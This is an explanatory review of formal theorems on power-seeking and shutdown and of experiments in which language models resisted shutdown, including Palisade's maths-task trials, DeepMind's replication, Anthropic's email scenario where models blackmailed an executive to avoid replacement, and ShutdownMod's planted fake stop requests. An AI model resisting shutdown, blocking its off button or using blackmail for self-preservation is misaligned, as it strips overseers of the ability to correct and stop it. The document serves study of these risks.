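Each of these examples takes in information and acts on it by producing an output, which it selects because it scores well. So none of the four properties follows from being a perceive-and-act agent or an optimizer. Improving the same kind of optimization doesn't add them either, since a faster route planner still keeps no record of the journey after it finishes.

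Behavioural wanting partly meets some of the conditions for seeking power. A system that keeps working towards an outcome for a month has a goal that lasts that long, but the goal may still be confined to one task or subject to firm limits. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which treats instrumental convergence as a conditional thesis, cautions that reasoning about evading shutdown or self-copying in a language model's answers doesn't establish that the model has a corresponding internal goal, or that it would behave the same way in other contexts.

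Developers could deliberately give an AI system several of the properties. Suppose a company puts a system in charge of its computer network for a year. The job gives the system a lasting goal, and the system can't do the job well without knowing which machines it runs on and who can switch them off. Many things outside the network also affect whether the network stays up. Whether the system would seek power would then depend largely on what else it had learned to care about, and how much. A good human administrator with the same job and knowledge still hands over the passwords when the company asks for them.

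## What the theorems on power and shutdown prove

Several researchers have tried to turn the informal argument for instrumental convergence into mathematics. They use phrases such as "seek power" and "avoid shutdown" in their results, but define them only in terms of states, actions and numbers, so someone could accept most of the proofs while denying that any machine wants anything.

Most of the theorems concern a *Markov decision process*, which is like a board game for one player. At each step, the player is in some state and picks an action. The action determines the next state or the probability of each possible next state. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy collects more reward, with later rewards usually counting for less. The player can be anything that follows a policy, even a printed list of moves.

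In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) hold the environment fixed and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

### Six orders of three rewards

Suppose a machine has two actions. One switches it off for good. The other leads to a room with two doors, and the machine stays for good behind whichever door it takes. Only the reward of the state where it ends up counts. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3:

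| Off | Door A | Door B | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | stay on, take door A |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | stay on, take door A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | stay on, take door B |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | stay on, take door B |

The best policy avoids shutdown in four of the six orders. Any three different numbers would give the same result, because only their order matters.

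To see why, take any reward function that makes "off" the best outcome. Swapping the rewards for "off" and door A makes door A best, and swapping those for "off" and door B makes door B best. So for every reward function that favours shutdown, two others favour staying on. With nine doors there are nine such swaps, and the best policy avoids shutdown in nine cases out of ten. With n doors the share is n/(n + 1).

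Turner and colleagues use swaps like these to reason about much larger environments. Suppose the futures that a system can reach by going right include a copy, with different states, of the futures it can reach by going left. Swapping the rewards of matching states then turns any reward function that favours left into one that favours right. Under some further conditions, right is therefore optimal for at least as many reward functions as left.

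Exact copies are rare in realistic environments. A second theorem therefore considers only long-run average reward, so only the states or cycles in which the system could remain forever have to match. Turner and colleagues apply it to the video game Pac-Man, when a ghost is just to the player's left. Going left leads to a single "game over" state, while thousands of other lasting outcomes require the player to survive. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, even though most of them don't resemble the game's score.

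The same theorem implies that a robot usually shouldn't stay at one particular spot in a room forever. Shutdown differs only in that the robot can pass through the spot on its way somewhere else, but can't do anything after it is turned off. So for most reward functions, the best long-run policy avoids shutdown altogether.

### What "power" means in the proofs

Turner and colleagues define a state's power as how well an optimal policy could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

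POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward any policy can collect starting from state s, and γ is the discount factor. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

If we draw every reward at random between 0 and 1, the "off" state has a power of 1/2, because the machine gets whatever reward that state has. The room with two doors has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the higher of two random rewards. With nine doors, its power would be 9/10.

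One action *seeks power* compared with another if it leads, on average, to states with more of this quantity. The definition depends only on where the action leads, so it applies even if someone takes the action by accident.

Turner and colleagues show with a counterexample that optimal policies need not seek power. In their example, a junction leads to three end states, and a shortcut leads to two of them. The junction has more power, 3/4 compared with 2/3, but the shortcut is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions because it reaches those two sooner.

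Their definition of power also differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. One possible policy is to buy the winning lottery ticket, so in the formal sense you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues notice this and offer a variant for limited agents, which measures how well the policies an agent knows about would do. Under that variant, an agent can gain power by learning more about its surroundings.

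As with Tarsney's definition, power in either of these senses needn't come at anyone else's expense. Thorstad points out that an agent could seek it to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but they say they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why power-seeking policies disempower others.

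Thorstad therefore thinks the theorem supports the wrong step of the risk argument. If a system is already trying to disempower humanity, a tendency to avoid shutdown would make it harder to stop, so the theorem may help to answer someone who says "we could just turn it off". But the argument first has to show that a wide range of systems would try to disempower humanity, and the theorem doesn't show this.

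### Choosing a destination with a pin

Real AI systems are rarely optimal at anything complicated. But in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show that similar results hold for systems that don't maximize reward. They also prove the n-to-one ratio in the example with the doors, where the earlier paper proved only that the larger set of options is optimal at least half the time.

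Here is how several kinds of system would behave in the case with two doors:

| How the system chooses | What happens over the six orders |
|---|---|
| Takes the end state with the highest reward | stays on in four |
| Takes the end state with the lowest reward | stays on in four |
| Picks an end state at random | stays on with probability 2/3 in every order |
| Picks at random among end states worth at least 2 | certainly stays on in two, and has an even chance in the other four |
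| Always switches itself off | never stays on |

Turner and Tadepalli call a way of choosing *retargetable* if changing its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. In these examples the setting is the reward function. When more outcomes require staying on than being off, there are more ways to redirect the system away from shutdown than towards it. The system in the last row isn't retargetable, because changing its reward function doesn't change what it does.

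The system that picks at random isn't even an optimizer, let alone something with behavioural wants. It usually stays on for the same reason that a driver who chose a destination by sticking a pin in a map would usually have to leave town. Only the destination is random, and the system must still be able to get there, which it couldn't reliably do if it acted at random at every step, like a driver turning the steering wheel at random.

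This makes the theorem very general, but it also means that "tends to seek power" in the paper's title claims little. If someone who picks destinations with a pin tends to seek power in this sense, we can't infer that a system that does so will fight anyone who blocks the road.

The result also depends on what the system is choosing between. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with five possible actions at the start, and imagine that the player will die unless it presses "down". If a system picks the action with the highest reward attached to it, four-fifths of the possible ways to rank the actions lead it to press something else and die. If it picks the best final outcome and works out how to get there, most reward functions lead it to press "down". Turner and Tadepalli consider the first kind of system less worrying but less useful. This matters when deciding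 whether to reward an AI system for each hour's work or for how a long project turns out, because only rewarding the project's outcome clearly trains it to select distant outcomes.

Better training methods are likely to be more retargetable. DQN, the Atari-playing system that Butlin discusses, isn't good enough at exploring to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no reward function based on the items collected will get it out. A better explorer will stay in the first room if a key there is worth more than a sword elsewhere, and will leave for the sword if we swap their values. Turner and Tadepalli expect that, for most reward functions, sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning will produce policies that seek power in the real world.

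They label part of the reasoning behind this as speculation. They suggest that a highly trained system may optimize goals represented inside it, and that different reward functions may produce different goals. So their argument for applying the proof to real systems relies on represented goals, though the proof itself does not. They also list exceptions, such as systems that can't be retargeted and systems whose interests match ours. For example, we would presumably want a map-making robot to avoid being deactivated by accident.

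### From counting to predicting

Four out of six is a share of reward functions, not a probability that a machine will stay on. To get a probability, we have to know how likely each order is:

P(stays on) = the total probability of the orders in which staying on is best

If all six orders are equally likely, the machine stays on 67 per cent of the time. But developers might take care to make "off" the best outcome, so that each of the two orders that favour it has a probability of 45 per cent and each of the other four has 2.5 per cent. The machine would then stay on only 10 per cent of the time, though the theorem would still be true.

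Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements of rewards may be likelier than others, and that designers usually try to specify good ones. They add that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The proof doesn't require the system to want anything, because it concerns only which policies score best. To apply it to a real system, we must also assume that training produces something close to an optimal policy, and that the reward function this policy fits isn't one of the minority under which shutting down scores best.

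Thorstad attacks the last premise with an example about helping an old lady across the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been one. If we add the options of blackmailing and murdering her, most ways of rearranging his values would favour a crime, but the danger is no greater. His upbringing didn't set his values at random, and Thorstad thinks training won't set a capable AI system's values at random either.

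This seems right as a criticism of counting reward functions, but it doesn't show that training will favour shutdown. Training that rewards a system for keeping a computer network running doesn't assign values at random either, and it might well produce a system that does better by its own standards if it stays on. We would have to examine the training to find out, and counting the possible reward functions wouldn't help much.

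Thorstad also argues that the count depends on how we describe shutdown. Suppose we replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the system can move between but never leave, where it only does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has three places to stay and the room still has two doors, three-fifths of the possible favourites are in Dreamland. The reasoning that led us to expect resistance to shutdown should now lead us to expect most systems to go to Dreamland voluntarily.

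Turner and colleagues could accept this, but then there would be an easy way to make AI systems safe. They could instead reply that an intelligent system would see that all the places in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad is very sympathetic to this reply, but it means that a system's choices depend on what it values about the states, not on how many of them we have drawn on the diagram. Gallow's random desires faced a similar objection.

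In a footnote to the 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli say they use "reward function" loosely, as if it described a trained system's goals. Turner had argued elsewhere that this is often a mistake. Reward is a signal that adjusts a network during training, and the trained network may not seek it, just as a pupil who practised the piano for praise may go on to play alone. Clark points out that Turner's objection also applies to the power-seeking theorems, because the optimal policy for a reward function may not resemble the policy we get by training with that function.

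In a later essay, *Dreams of AI alignment*, Turner criticized suggestive names more generally. He drew on an old complaint about programmers who call part of a program "understand" or "goal" and then assume that it understands or has a goal. He thinks people often compress detailed arguments about AI risk into versions that depend on such names. One reader who broadly agreed said that "optimizer", "utility" and "agent" are among the worst such names when applied to language models. Another agreed that people need to think about what training does, but thought the terms do little harm once someone has used them long enough to forget their everyday meanings.

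In the proof of Turner's theorem, "tend" refers to a majority of reward functions, and "seek" refers to where an action leads. These are the words most likely to mislead, because "Optimal policies tend to seek power" sounds like a description of how a certain kind of creature behaves.

### What training leaves open

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to get closer to real systems by taking training into account. They assume that a system has learned one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. The system then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or avoid doing so. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that it is likely to avoid shutdown.

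Suppose a warehouse robot has learned to do well in every room it visited during training. It now comes to an unfamiliar corridor with an off switch at one end and three new rooms at the other. Its training determined which rewards fit its behaviour in the old rooms, but not the rewards for being switched off or entering the new rooms. If every assignment of those rewards is equally likely, the chance that at least one new room is better than being off is three in four.

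In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) explains how the proof reaches this kind of result. It starts with any reward function under which shutting down is best, then swaps the reward for being off with the reward for a state the system could keep returning to. As long as the system doesn't discount later rewards too heavily, shutdown is no longer best. Each further state of this kind allows another swap, so adding more of them can make the chance of shutdown as small as we like.

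The weak point is the assumption that all goals consistent with training are equally likely. Thorstad imagines someone who comes across an unattended pet albino snake for the first time. They could steal the snake, kill it or use it to scare children, but they will probably walk away because they have learned not to steal. Likewise, a language model trained on text about snakes, theft and pets can apply what it learned to new cases, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

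Thorstad is right that neural networks can apply what they learned from similar cases to unfamiliar states. But this could also make them harder to shut down if, as Soares expects, skill at getting past ordinary obstacles carries over to shutdown. Thorstad accepts that people might reasonably worry about training that contains few shutdown requests, but he denies that Krakovna and Kramar's theorem supports that worry.

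Their proof assumes only that the robot's behaviour fits some reward function in both old and new situations, not that the robot represents the function or has feelings about being off. But we can't establish even that much from its training record, because the robot might behave consistently in the warehouse and not steer towards anything in the corridor.

Tarsney argues that any theorem that depends on substantial assumptions about goals or situations can give only limited support to instrumental convergence, which is supposed to hold for a wide range of both.

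### The shutdown button

Other work starts from the kind of system we would like to have. In 2015, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong introduced the idea of a *corrigible* system, which meets four conditions:

- It tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break.
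- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

A kettle tolerates being switched off, but it won't repair its own switch. So corrigibility requires more than a lack of resistance.

Elliott Thornley's 2024 paper "The Shutdown Problem" concentrates on a narrower task. We want a system that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves theorems about why this is difficult. His first theorem concerns a system that can leave the button alone, make it less likely that someone will press it, or make it more likely. It relies on six assumptions:

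- The system's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of getting something it likes more.
- Shifting probability between two things it is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
- It predicts what it would choose later, and uses these predictions to decide what to do now.
- It is indifferent to attempted button manipulation. In other words, it doesn't mind whether it has interfered with the button, only what happens as a result.

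Given these assumptions, the system will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

For example, suppose a system values carrying on at 10 and being shut down at 4. If it leaves the button alone, there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will press it, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. Blocking the button lowers that chance to 5 per cent and raises the expected value to 9.7. Pressing it, with a 95 per cent chance of success, would lower the expected value to 4.3. The system therefore blocks the button. The theorem doesn't depend on these numbers, because it follows from the order of the system's preferences and the assumptions listed above.

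In this example, the system loses nothing by blocking the button. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on how the law should deal with stopping AI agents, emphasizes that Thornley's theorems also cover systems that will give something up to control the button. The qualities that make a system useful can strengthen its incentive to do so. A patient system, for instance, gives more weight to everything it could achieve later, so it may accept a larger loss now to stay on. If designers try to prevent this by making the system lose something when it interferes, they have to ensure that the loss is always greater than what the system would gain.

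For most of Thornley's proof, "prefers" can mean only that the system would reliably choose one thing over another. The system needn't fear being off. But the fifth assumption requires it to predict its own future choices and act on those predictions, or at least behave as though it did. A real system would probably need to represent the button and what pressing it does. Thornley's theorem therefore assumes more about a system than the theorems about reward functions do.

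It also requires the system to have a preference about whether someone presses the button. An agent can have a preferential gap instead, as in the case of the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Thornley has proposed training systems to have no preference between a longer run and a shorter one, but still have preferences between runs of the same length. Such a system would try to do well in whatever time it had, and wouldn't try to get more.

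As Thorstad describes it, Carissa Cullen and colleagues have tested this idea on simple agents that collect coins on a grid. In one of his examples, the game lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary reinforcement learner presses the button because it can then collect both coins. An agent trained on the new scheme randomizes between the short and long games, so it often finishes with fewer coins. Thorstad objects that this loss in performance could be very large, since a system often needs more time to do something useful. Cullen and colleagues are aware of the problem. Whether the training is worth the loss depends on how likely systems are to resist shutdown without it.

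### A dog told to drop it

Thorstad doesn't dispute Thornley's proof, but he thinks it leaves out what happens when someone asks the system to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which picked up something foul on a walk and dropped it when he told it to. The dog has an *unconditional preference* for eating what it finds, but it also has a *conditional preference* for dropping it if its owner tells it to. Thornley's theorem shows what follows from the system's unconditional preferences, whereas the risk argument concerns systems that keep resisting after people have asked them to stop.

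A request could affect a system's decision in two ways. It might change what the system believes. In the earlier example, the system valued carrying on at 10 and being off at 4. If an urgent request convinces it that carrying on has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster worth −1,000, the expected value of carrying on falls to

0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−1,000) = −10.2

The system now does better if it is off. All six of Thornley's assumptions still hold, but they no longer lead it to block the button.

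A system might also care about respecting people's wishes for its own sake. It could then object to blocking the button after someone had asked it to stop, even if everything else turned out the same. Such a system would violate the assumption of indifference to attempted button manipulation, so the proof wouldn't apply to it.

The change in belief helps only if people are trying to prevent something that the system also regards as bad. If a system cares only about the decimals of pi, it can learn from a request to stop that people are worried, but it has no reason to share the worry. It may even conclude that it should quickly block the button. Thorstad recognizes that defenders of the risk argument could assume that systems will be badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them. But he says that they would have to defend this assumption, and that Thornley's theorem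 doesn't support it.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as part of an *assistance game*, in which a machine tries to help a person but is unsure what the person wants. The machine can follow the person's instruction, block its own shutdown or cause it. The aim is to make blocking shutdown always the worse choice when the person wants the machine off, and causing it always the worse choice when the person wants the machine on. As the title suggests, the paper holds that uncertainty about what the person wants isn't enough alone.

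Thornley argues that it would be hard to train a system to dislike interfering with its shutdown button. Thorstad replies that we would need to do this only if the system were otherwise disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. He considers failing to do everything we want a much smaller fault, and gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but won't eat him.

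Dogs are reassuring partly because people have bred and trained them for thousands of years, and an untrained puppy may well swallow what it has found. The example shows that a creature can want to carry on and still stop when told to, but not that AI training produces systems like this, or that such a system would still stop when it had a great deal to gain by ignoring the request.

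## What the shutdown experiments show

Since 2025, several groups have interrupted language models in the middle of a task to see whether they stop when told to. Some models often carried on. Observers have explained this in very different ways, from a simple misunderstanding to a will to live. At least four explanations fit the basic observation:

- **Misread instructions.** The model takes the shutdown notice for something other than an order to stop, such as part of a puzzle.
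- **Completing the current task.** The model carries on because its work is unfinished.
- **A general tendency to stay running.** Training has made the model avoid being stopped, whether or not that would interfere with its present task.
- **A desire to survive.** The model values its own continued existence and acts for that reason.

They predict different things when the prompt or the task changes:

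| Explanation | The prompt ranks shutdown above the task | Shutdown comes after the task is finished | The model has another task, or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | resistance disappears | disappears | depends on how confusing the new situation is |
| Completing the current task | falls, if the model follows the ranking | disappears | appears whenever work is unfinished |
| General tendency to stay running | may fall, but returns when the wording is loose | remains | appears in most tasks, and without one |
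| Desire to survive | falls only if the model wants something else more | remains | appears wherever the model's existence seems to be at stake |

More than one of these could be true of the same model. The last two are hard to tell apart because both predict resistance across many tasks. But a general tendency might be only a habit, whereas a desire to survive requires the system to represent itself and value its own continuation. A system with that desire should sometimes abandon its task to stay on. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo similarly says in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* that a system that intrinsically cared about existing would not put a user's goals before its own existence.

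### A list of maths problems

The largest study, by the independent research group Palisade Research, is *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), which reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. The model has to answer a list of maths questions, using a command to request each one. Partway through, a notice warns that the next request will shut the model down. A model counts as resisting if it interferes with the shutdown and goes on to answer more questions.

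According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time when nobody had told them to allow shutdown. He doesn't find this surprising, since the researchers had asked the models to complete a task and given them no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. When the user's message told the models to comply, GPT-5's rate fell to 0 and o3's to 2 per cent. Grok 4 was more stubborn:

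| Instruction in the user's message | Grok 4's rate of resistance |
|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 72% |
| Allow shutdown even if it interferes with the task | 67% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over literally any other instruction | 2% |

Misreading doesn't explain the second row very well. The prompt there says that shutdown should go ahead even at the expense of the task, which leaves little to misread, yet Grok 4's rate hardly fell. It fell sharply only when the researchers ranked the instruction above everything else. We would expect this if the model had been giving the task more weight than the instruction.

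Published summaries of the study give different figures. Schlatter and colleagues report that some models interfered with shutdown up to 97 per cent of the time (confidence interval 96 to 98), even when explicitly told not to. That is higher than the rates Thorstad gives for models with no such instruction. The difference could be due to where the instruction was placed. To the researchers' surprise, models were consistently less likely to obey it in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than in the user's message. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, gives about 90 per cent for Grok 4 under a strengthened instruction, whereas Thorstad gives 2 per cent for the strongest wording. Either Chin and Thorstad are describing different conditions or one of them is mistaken.

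### When the instructions are clear

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, built a similar test in 2025 and read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote down as it worked. Their measure was stricter than Palisade's. A model complied only if it responded to the notice by immediately requesting the next problem, so a model that first saved its work or submitted its answers early counted as not complying. They ran each version 1,000 times:

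| What the model was facing | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, and an instruction to comply | 84% |
| An instruction that complying comes before everything else, and that the model should keep requesting problems | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| The original instructions, but shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

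They also tried the last three versions on o3 and o4-mini, in samples of 500, and neither model tried to avoid shutdown.

In a third of the runs in which Gemini didn't comply, its written reasoning included the possibility that the notice was part of the real challenge. Fewer runs failed after an advance warning, but the same possibility appeared in 89 per cent of those failures. The researchers compared the model to someone in an escape room who is about to take the key to the next door when a voice announces that taking it will end the game early. Most players would assume that the announcement was part of the puzzle. A critic of this explanation compared the original test to a maths quiz in which pupils have been told to let anyone take their pen, and few would hide it.

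The last row of the table is the strongest evidence against a general tendency or a desire to survive as the main cause, because shutdown threatened the models' existence as much after the task as during it. The threat to wipe the model is weaker evidence, because Gemini's reasoning often treated the whole situation as simulated and the model may not have registered the threat as real. The measure would also score a model that ignored the notice altogether as complying, because that model would go on to request the next problem.

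A small replication helps with this last worry. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, a participant ran Palisade's code on o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15 per cent of 100 runs, compared with Palisade's 23 per cent. With wording like DeepMind's, it resisted in none of another 100 runs, and the transcripts showed that it acknowledged the notice before it stopped.

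Zero resistance in a sample doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If a model resists with probability p, the chance of seeing no resistance in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model resists shutdown with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no resistance in n independent runs falls below 5 per cent once p is larger than about 3/n. So 1,000 runs without resistance make a rate above 0.3 per cent unlikely, while 100 such runs only make a rate above 3 per cent unlikely. A model that passed the larger test could still resist 3,000 out of a million shutdown notices.

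Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not claim that their wording would work everywhere. They tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own test and found them less effective than their own. They concluded that models are so sensitive to the wording of instructions that the test reveals very little about self-preservation. Their results did not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, they said. They thought the resistance pointed to a risk of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm.

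Chin reports that models resisted shutdown more when Palisade's researchers told them that they would never run again, and that Palisade labelled this "survival behaviour". Both the survival explanation and the task-completion explanation predict this increase. A permanent shutdown also means that the model will never finish its task, whereas an ordinary one might be followed by a restart. To separate the two explanations, researchers could tell the model that it will never run again but that another system will complete its work.

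### Narrow and general convergence

In discussing these results, Nanda distinguished two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the *narrow* kind, a model acts to prevent shutdown because shutdown would stop it from completing a task it was instructed to do. In the *general* kind, training has led the model to preserve itself whenever it has the choice, even if instructions can override this. He thought that instruction-following and narrow convergence completely explained the maths-problem results. The results didn't rule out the general kind, but he no longer thought they were evidence for it.

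A critic replied that the theory had always predicted narrow convergence. Staying on helps with many tasks, so a model could work this out afresh in every conversation, without any goal that lasted from one to the next. It would then behave much as if it had a lasting goal of surviving. Someone else remarked that narrow convergence would be frightening enough in an AI system told to run a paperclip factory.

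Nanda agreed that this would be dangerous, but thought the difference mattered for safety. If a model's goals come from its instructions, people can add an instruction that obeying a shutdown order always comes first, and he expected better models to be better at understanding such limits. He described a model that adopts the goal in its prompt as a "powerful and dangerous tool", and one with a goal that carries over between contexts as "a dangerous agent in its own right". The critic doubted that anyone could write an instruction against every harmful thing that might help with a task. An instruction about shutdown may stop a model from resisting shutdown, but won't necessarily stop the model from doing something else its user would hate. He predicted that a broad instruction to obey the user's intent wouldn't have removed the resistance. Nanda accepted the prediction, but thought the reason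 was that the model had difficulty working out what the user intended in such a strange situation.

Commentators on the shutdown experiments agreed about most of the facts. Wanting in the narrow sense is enough for a system with a goal to resist shutdown, as Thornley's theorem about the shutdown button would lead us to expect if the system prefers to carry on. But the risk argument needs more than this, because the goal may end with the task and the user may be able to change it.

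When people treated DeepMind's work as a refutation, one of Palisade's researchers pointed out that Palisade had never claimed to have found a survival motive. The title of its paper attributes the resistance to incomplete tasks. The same researcher said that he and Nanda agreed that much of the behaviour came from something like a drive to complete tasks. He also conceded that an experimenter who searches enough can find a prompt that produces or removes almost any behaviour, so readers need to know how hard the experimenter searched. Palisade had found resistance in about the second thing it tried, but nobody yet knows how to get from examples like this to an account of why models behave as they do.

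### Blackmail in the company inbox

The results of an experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, which Anthropic published in June 2025, are harder to explain as attempts to finish a task. As Chin describes it, the researchers put 16 models from several companies in charge of a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the messages reveal that an executive plans to shut the model down later that day, and that he is having an affair. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Across the scenarios, most of the models resorted to blackmail, corporate spying or something similar when the researchers removed the less harmful options. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

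In another version, the researchers gave the models no explicit goal, and the emails said that the replacement would have exactly the same priorities. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail. Some wrote that shutting them down must be bad for the company because they had served it well. Others wrote that the replacement's priorities might not really be the same, or simply that self-preservation was critical. Lynch and colleagues thought the behaviour probably came from a combination of an inherent desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up.

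This version is better evidence for a general tendency than the maths-problem tests, since there was no assigned task for the shutdown to interrupt. But models are trained on many thrillers, and an inbox that contains an affair, a deadline and no acceptable way out strongly suggests that blackmail comes next. The model could be continuing the story in the most natural way. Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the scenario as real in its written reasoning than when it treated it as a test. That counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a character in a story would also treat the events as real.

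Lynch and colleagues stressed that the scenarios were artificial and that they had not seen such behaviour in real use. In a follow-up published in May 2026, Anthropic reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent by training on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI. Chin reports that more recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original test. Anthropic also found other worrying behaviour in tests of autonomous work, such as secret tampering with code. Chin concludes that the same underlying motive will reappear in another form. This assumes that a single motive is behind all of these behaviours, which the studies he describes don't show.

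### Stop requests during ordinary work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), the newest and broadest test, uses recordings of AI agents at work instead of maths puzzles or melodramatic scenarios. The team, which includes Thornley, cut off a recording, inserted a request to stop and asked a model to respond. The model could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from the authorized operator. They tested seven models on tasks from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and on recorded sessions with software developers. Each model received six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests. The team counted a response as non-compliant if the model postponed stopping, refused or kept working.

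The rate of non-compliance was 0.8 per cent on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent in the developers' sessions. The highest rate for any model was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench. These rates are far below Palisade's, although the tests count much milder behaviour as non-compliance. A model failed if it issued one more work command, even if it did nothing to interfere with the shutdown.

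The variations help to separate the explanations. Misreading and doubt clearly play a part. Without the signature check, Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench rose to 47.5 per cent, and Claude Fable 5's rose from 0 to 23 per cent. One of the six requests was a warning that the model had used 95 per cent of its budget, with an order to terminate immediately. Kimi K3 took this as a reason to hurry and responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

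Some of the non-compliance was also sensible caution. If a model obeys every message that tells it to stop, anyone who can put text in front of it can switch it off. The researchers planted fake stop requests in files that the models had to read, where the right response was to keep working. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 fake requests, while Qwen stopped for none.

There is also evidence that unfinished work matters. In all three settings, the rate of non-compliance was lowest when models were told that the team had cancelled the task and would not use their changes. This was the only one of the six requests that didn't explicitly order the model to stop. The task-completion explanation predicts this result, because cancellation removes the reason to finish, whereas a general tendency to stay running would not obviously predict it. On SWE-bench, models were also less compliant late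 in the recording than at the start, partly because more of them claimed to be nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, Qwen's rate of non-compliance fell from 21.6 per cent early on to 2.9 per cent at the end, mostly because it described fewer of the requests as suspicious.

In 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses in the developers' sessions, the model carried on even after the signature check had confirmed the request. In one case, Kimi verified the request and then postponed stopping because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. None of the most common reasons the models gave concerned staying in existence. But Biyani and colleagues warn that stated reasons don't establish a model's underlying motivation. About half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench included no reason.

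### Where a general tendency could come from

Palisade's researchers have suggested that reinforcement learning on maths and coding might produce resistance. This training rewards a model mainly for reaching the right answer, so it may also reward getting round obstacles. The habit would support only the second explanation if it stayed within such tasks, but it would be the general tendency described in the third if it spread to situations with no task to complete.

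Training a model in one area can unexpectedly change its behaviour in others. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for ordinary-looking training data that had this effect. Resisting shutdown was one of the eight behaviours they looked for, and they found thousands of suitable datasets across the eight. When researchers examined a selection of these datasets and tried to pick a behaviour that each would produce, they were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

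This shows that a tendency to resist shutdown can arise without anyone noticing its source, but not that commercial training produces one. Ye and colleagues deliberately searched for data with these effects, and measured models' written answers to questions, which may differ from what the models would do with real tools.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring the tendency more directly by looking for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions, so that conflicting instructions don't confound the result. For example, a model might recommend replacing an old system with a better one when it is a neutral adviser, but recommend keeping the old system when the model itself is that system. If this happened across many cases, it would be hard to attribute to an unfinished task.

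### From the laboratory to a catastrophe

People who cite these experiments as evidence of existential risk have to get from systems that resist shutdown in a test to systems that would resist it while causing a catastrophe. Thorstad divides the argument into three claims:

1. Some leading AI systems resist shutdown in some situations.
2. Without substantial intervention, some leading future systems probably will too.
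3. Without substantial intervention, some of them will probably resist when their actions would lead to existential catastrophe.

He doesn't expect opponents to dispute the first two claims. But he gives four reasons why Palisade's study only weakly supports the third. The models in the study weren't doing anything harmful, it was one study of one task, most of the stubborn resistance came from one of the thirteen models, and DeepMind's clearer instructions removed the behaviour.

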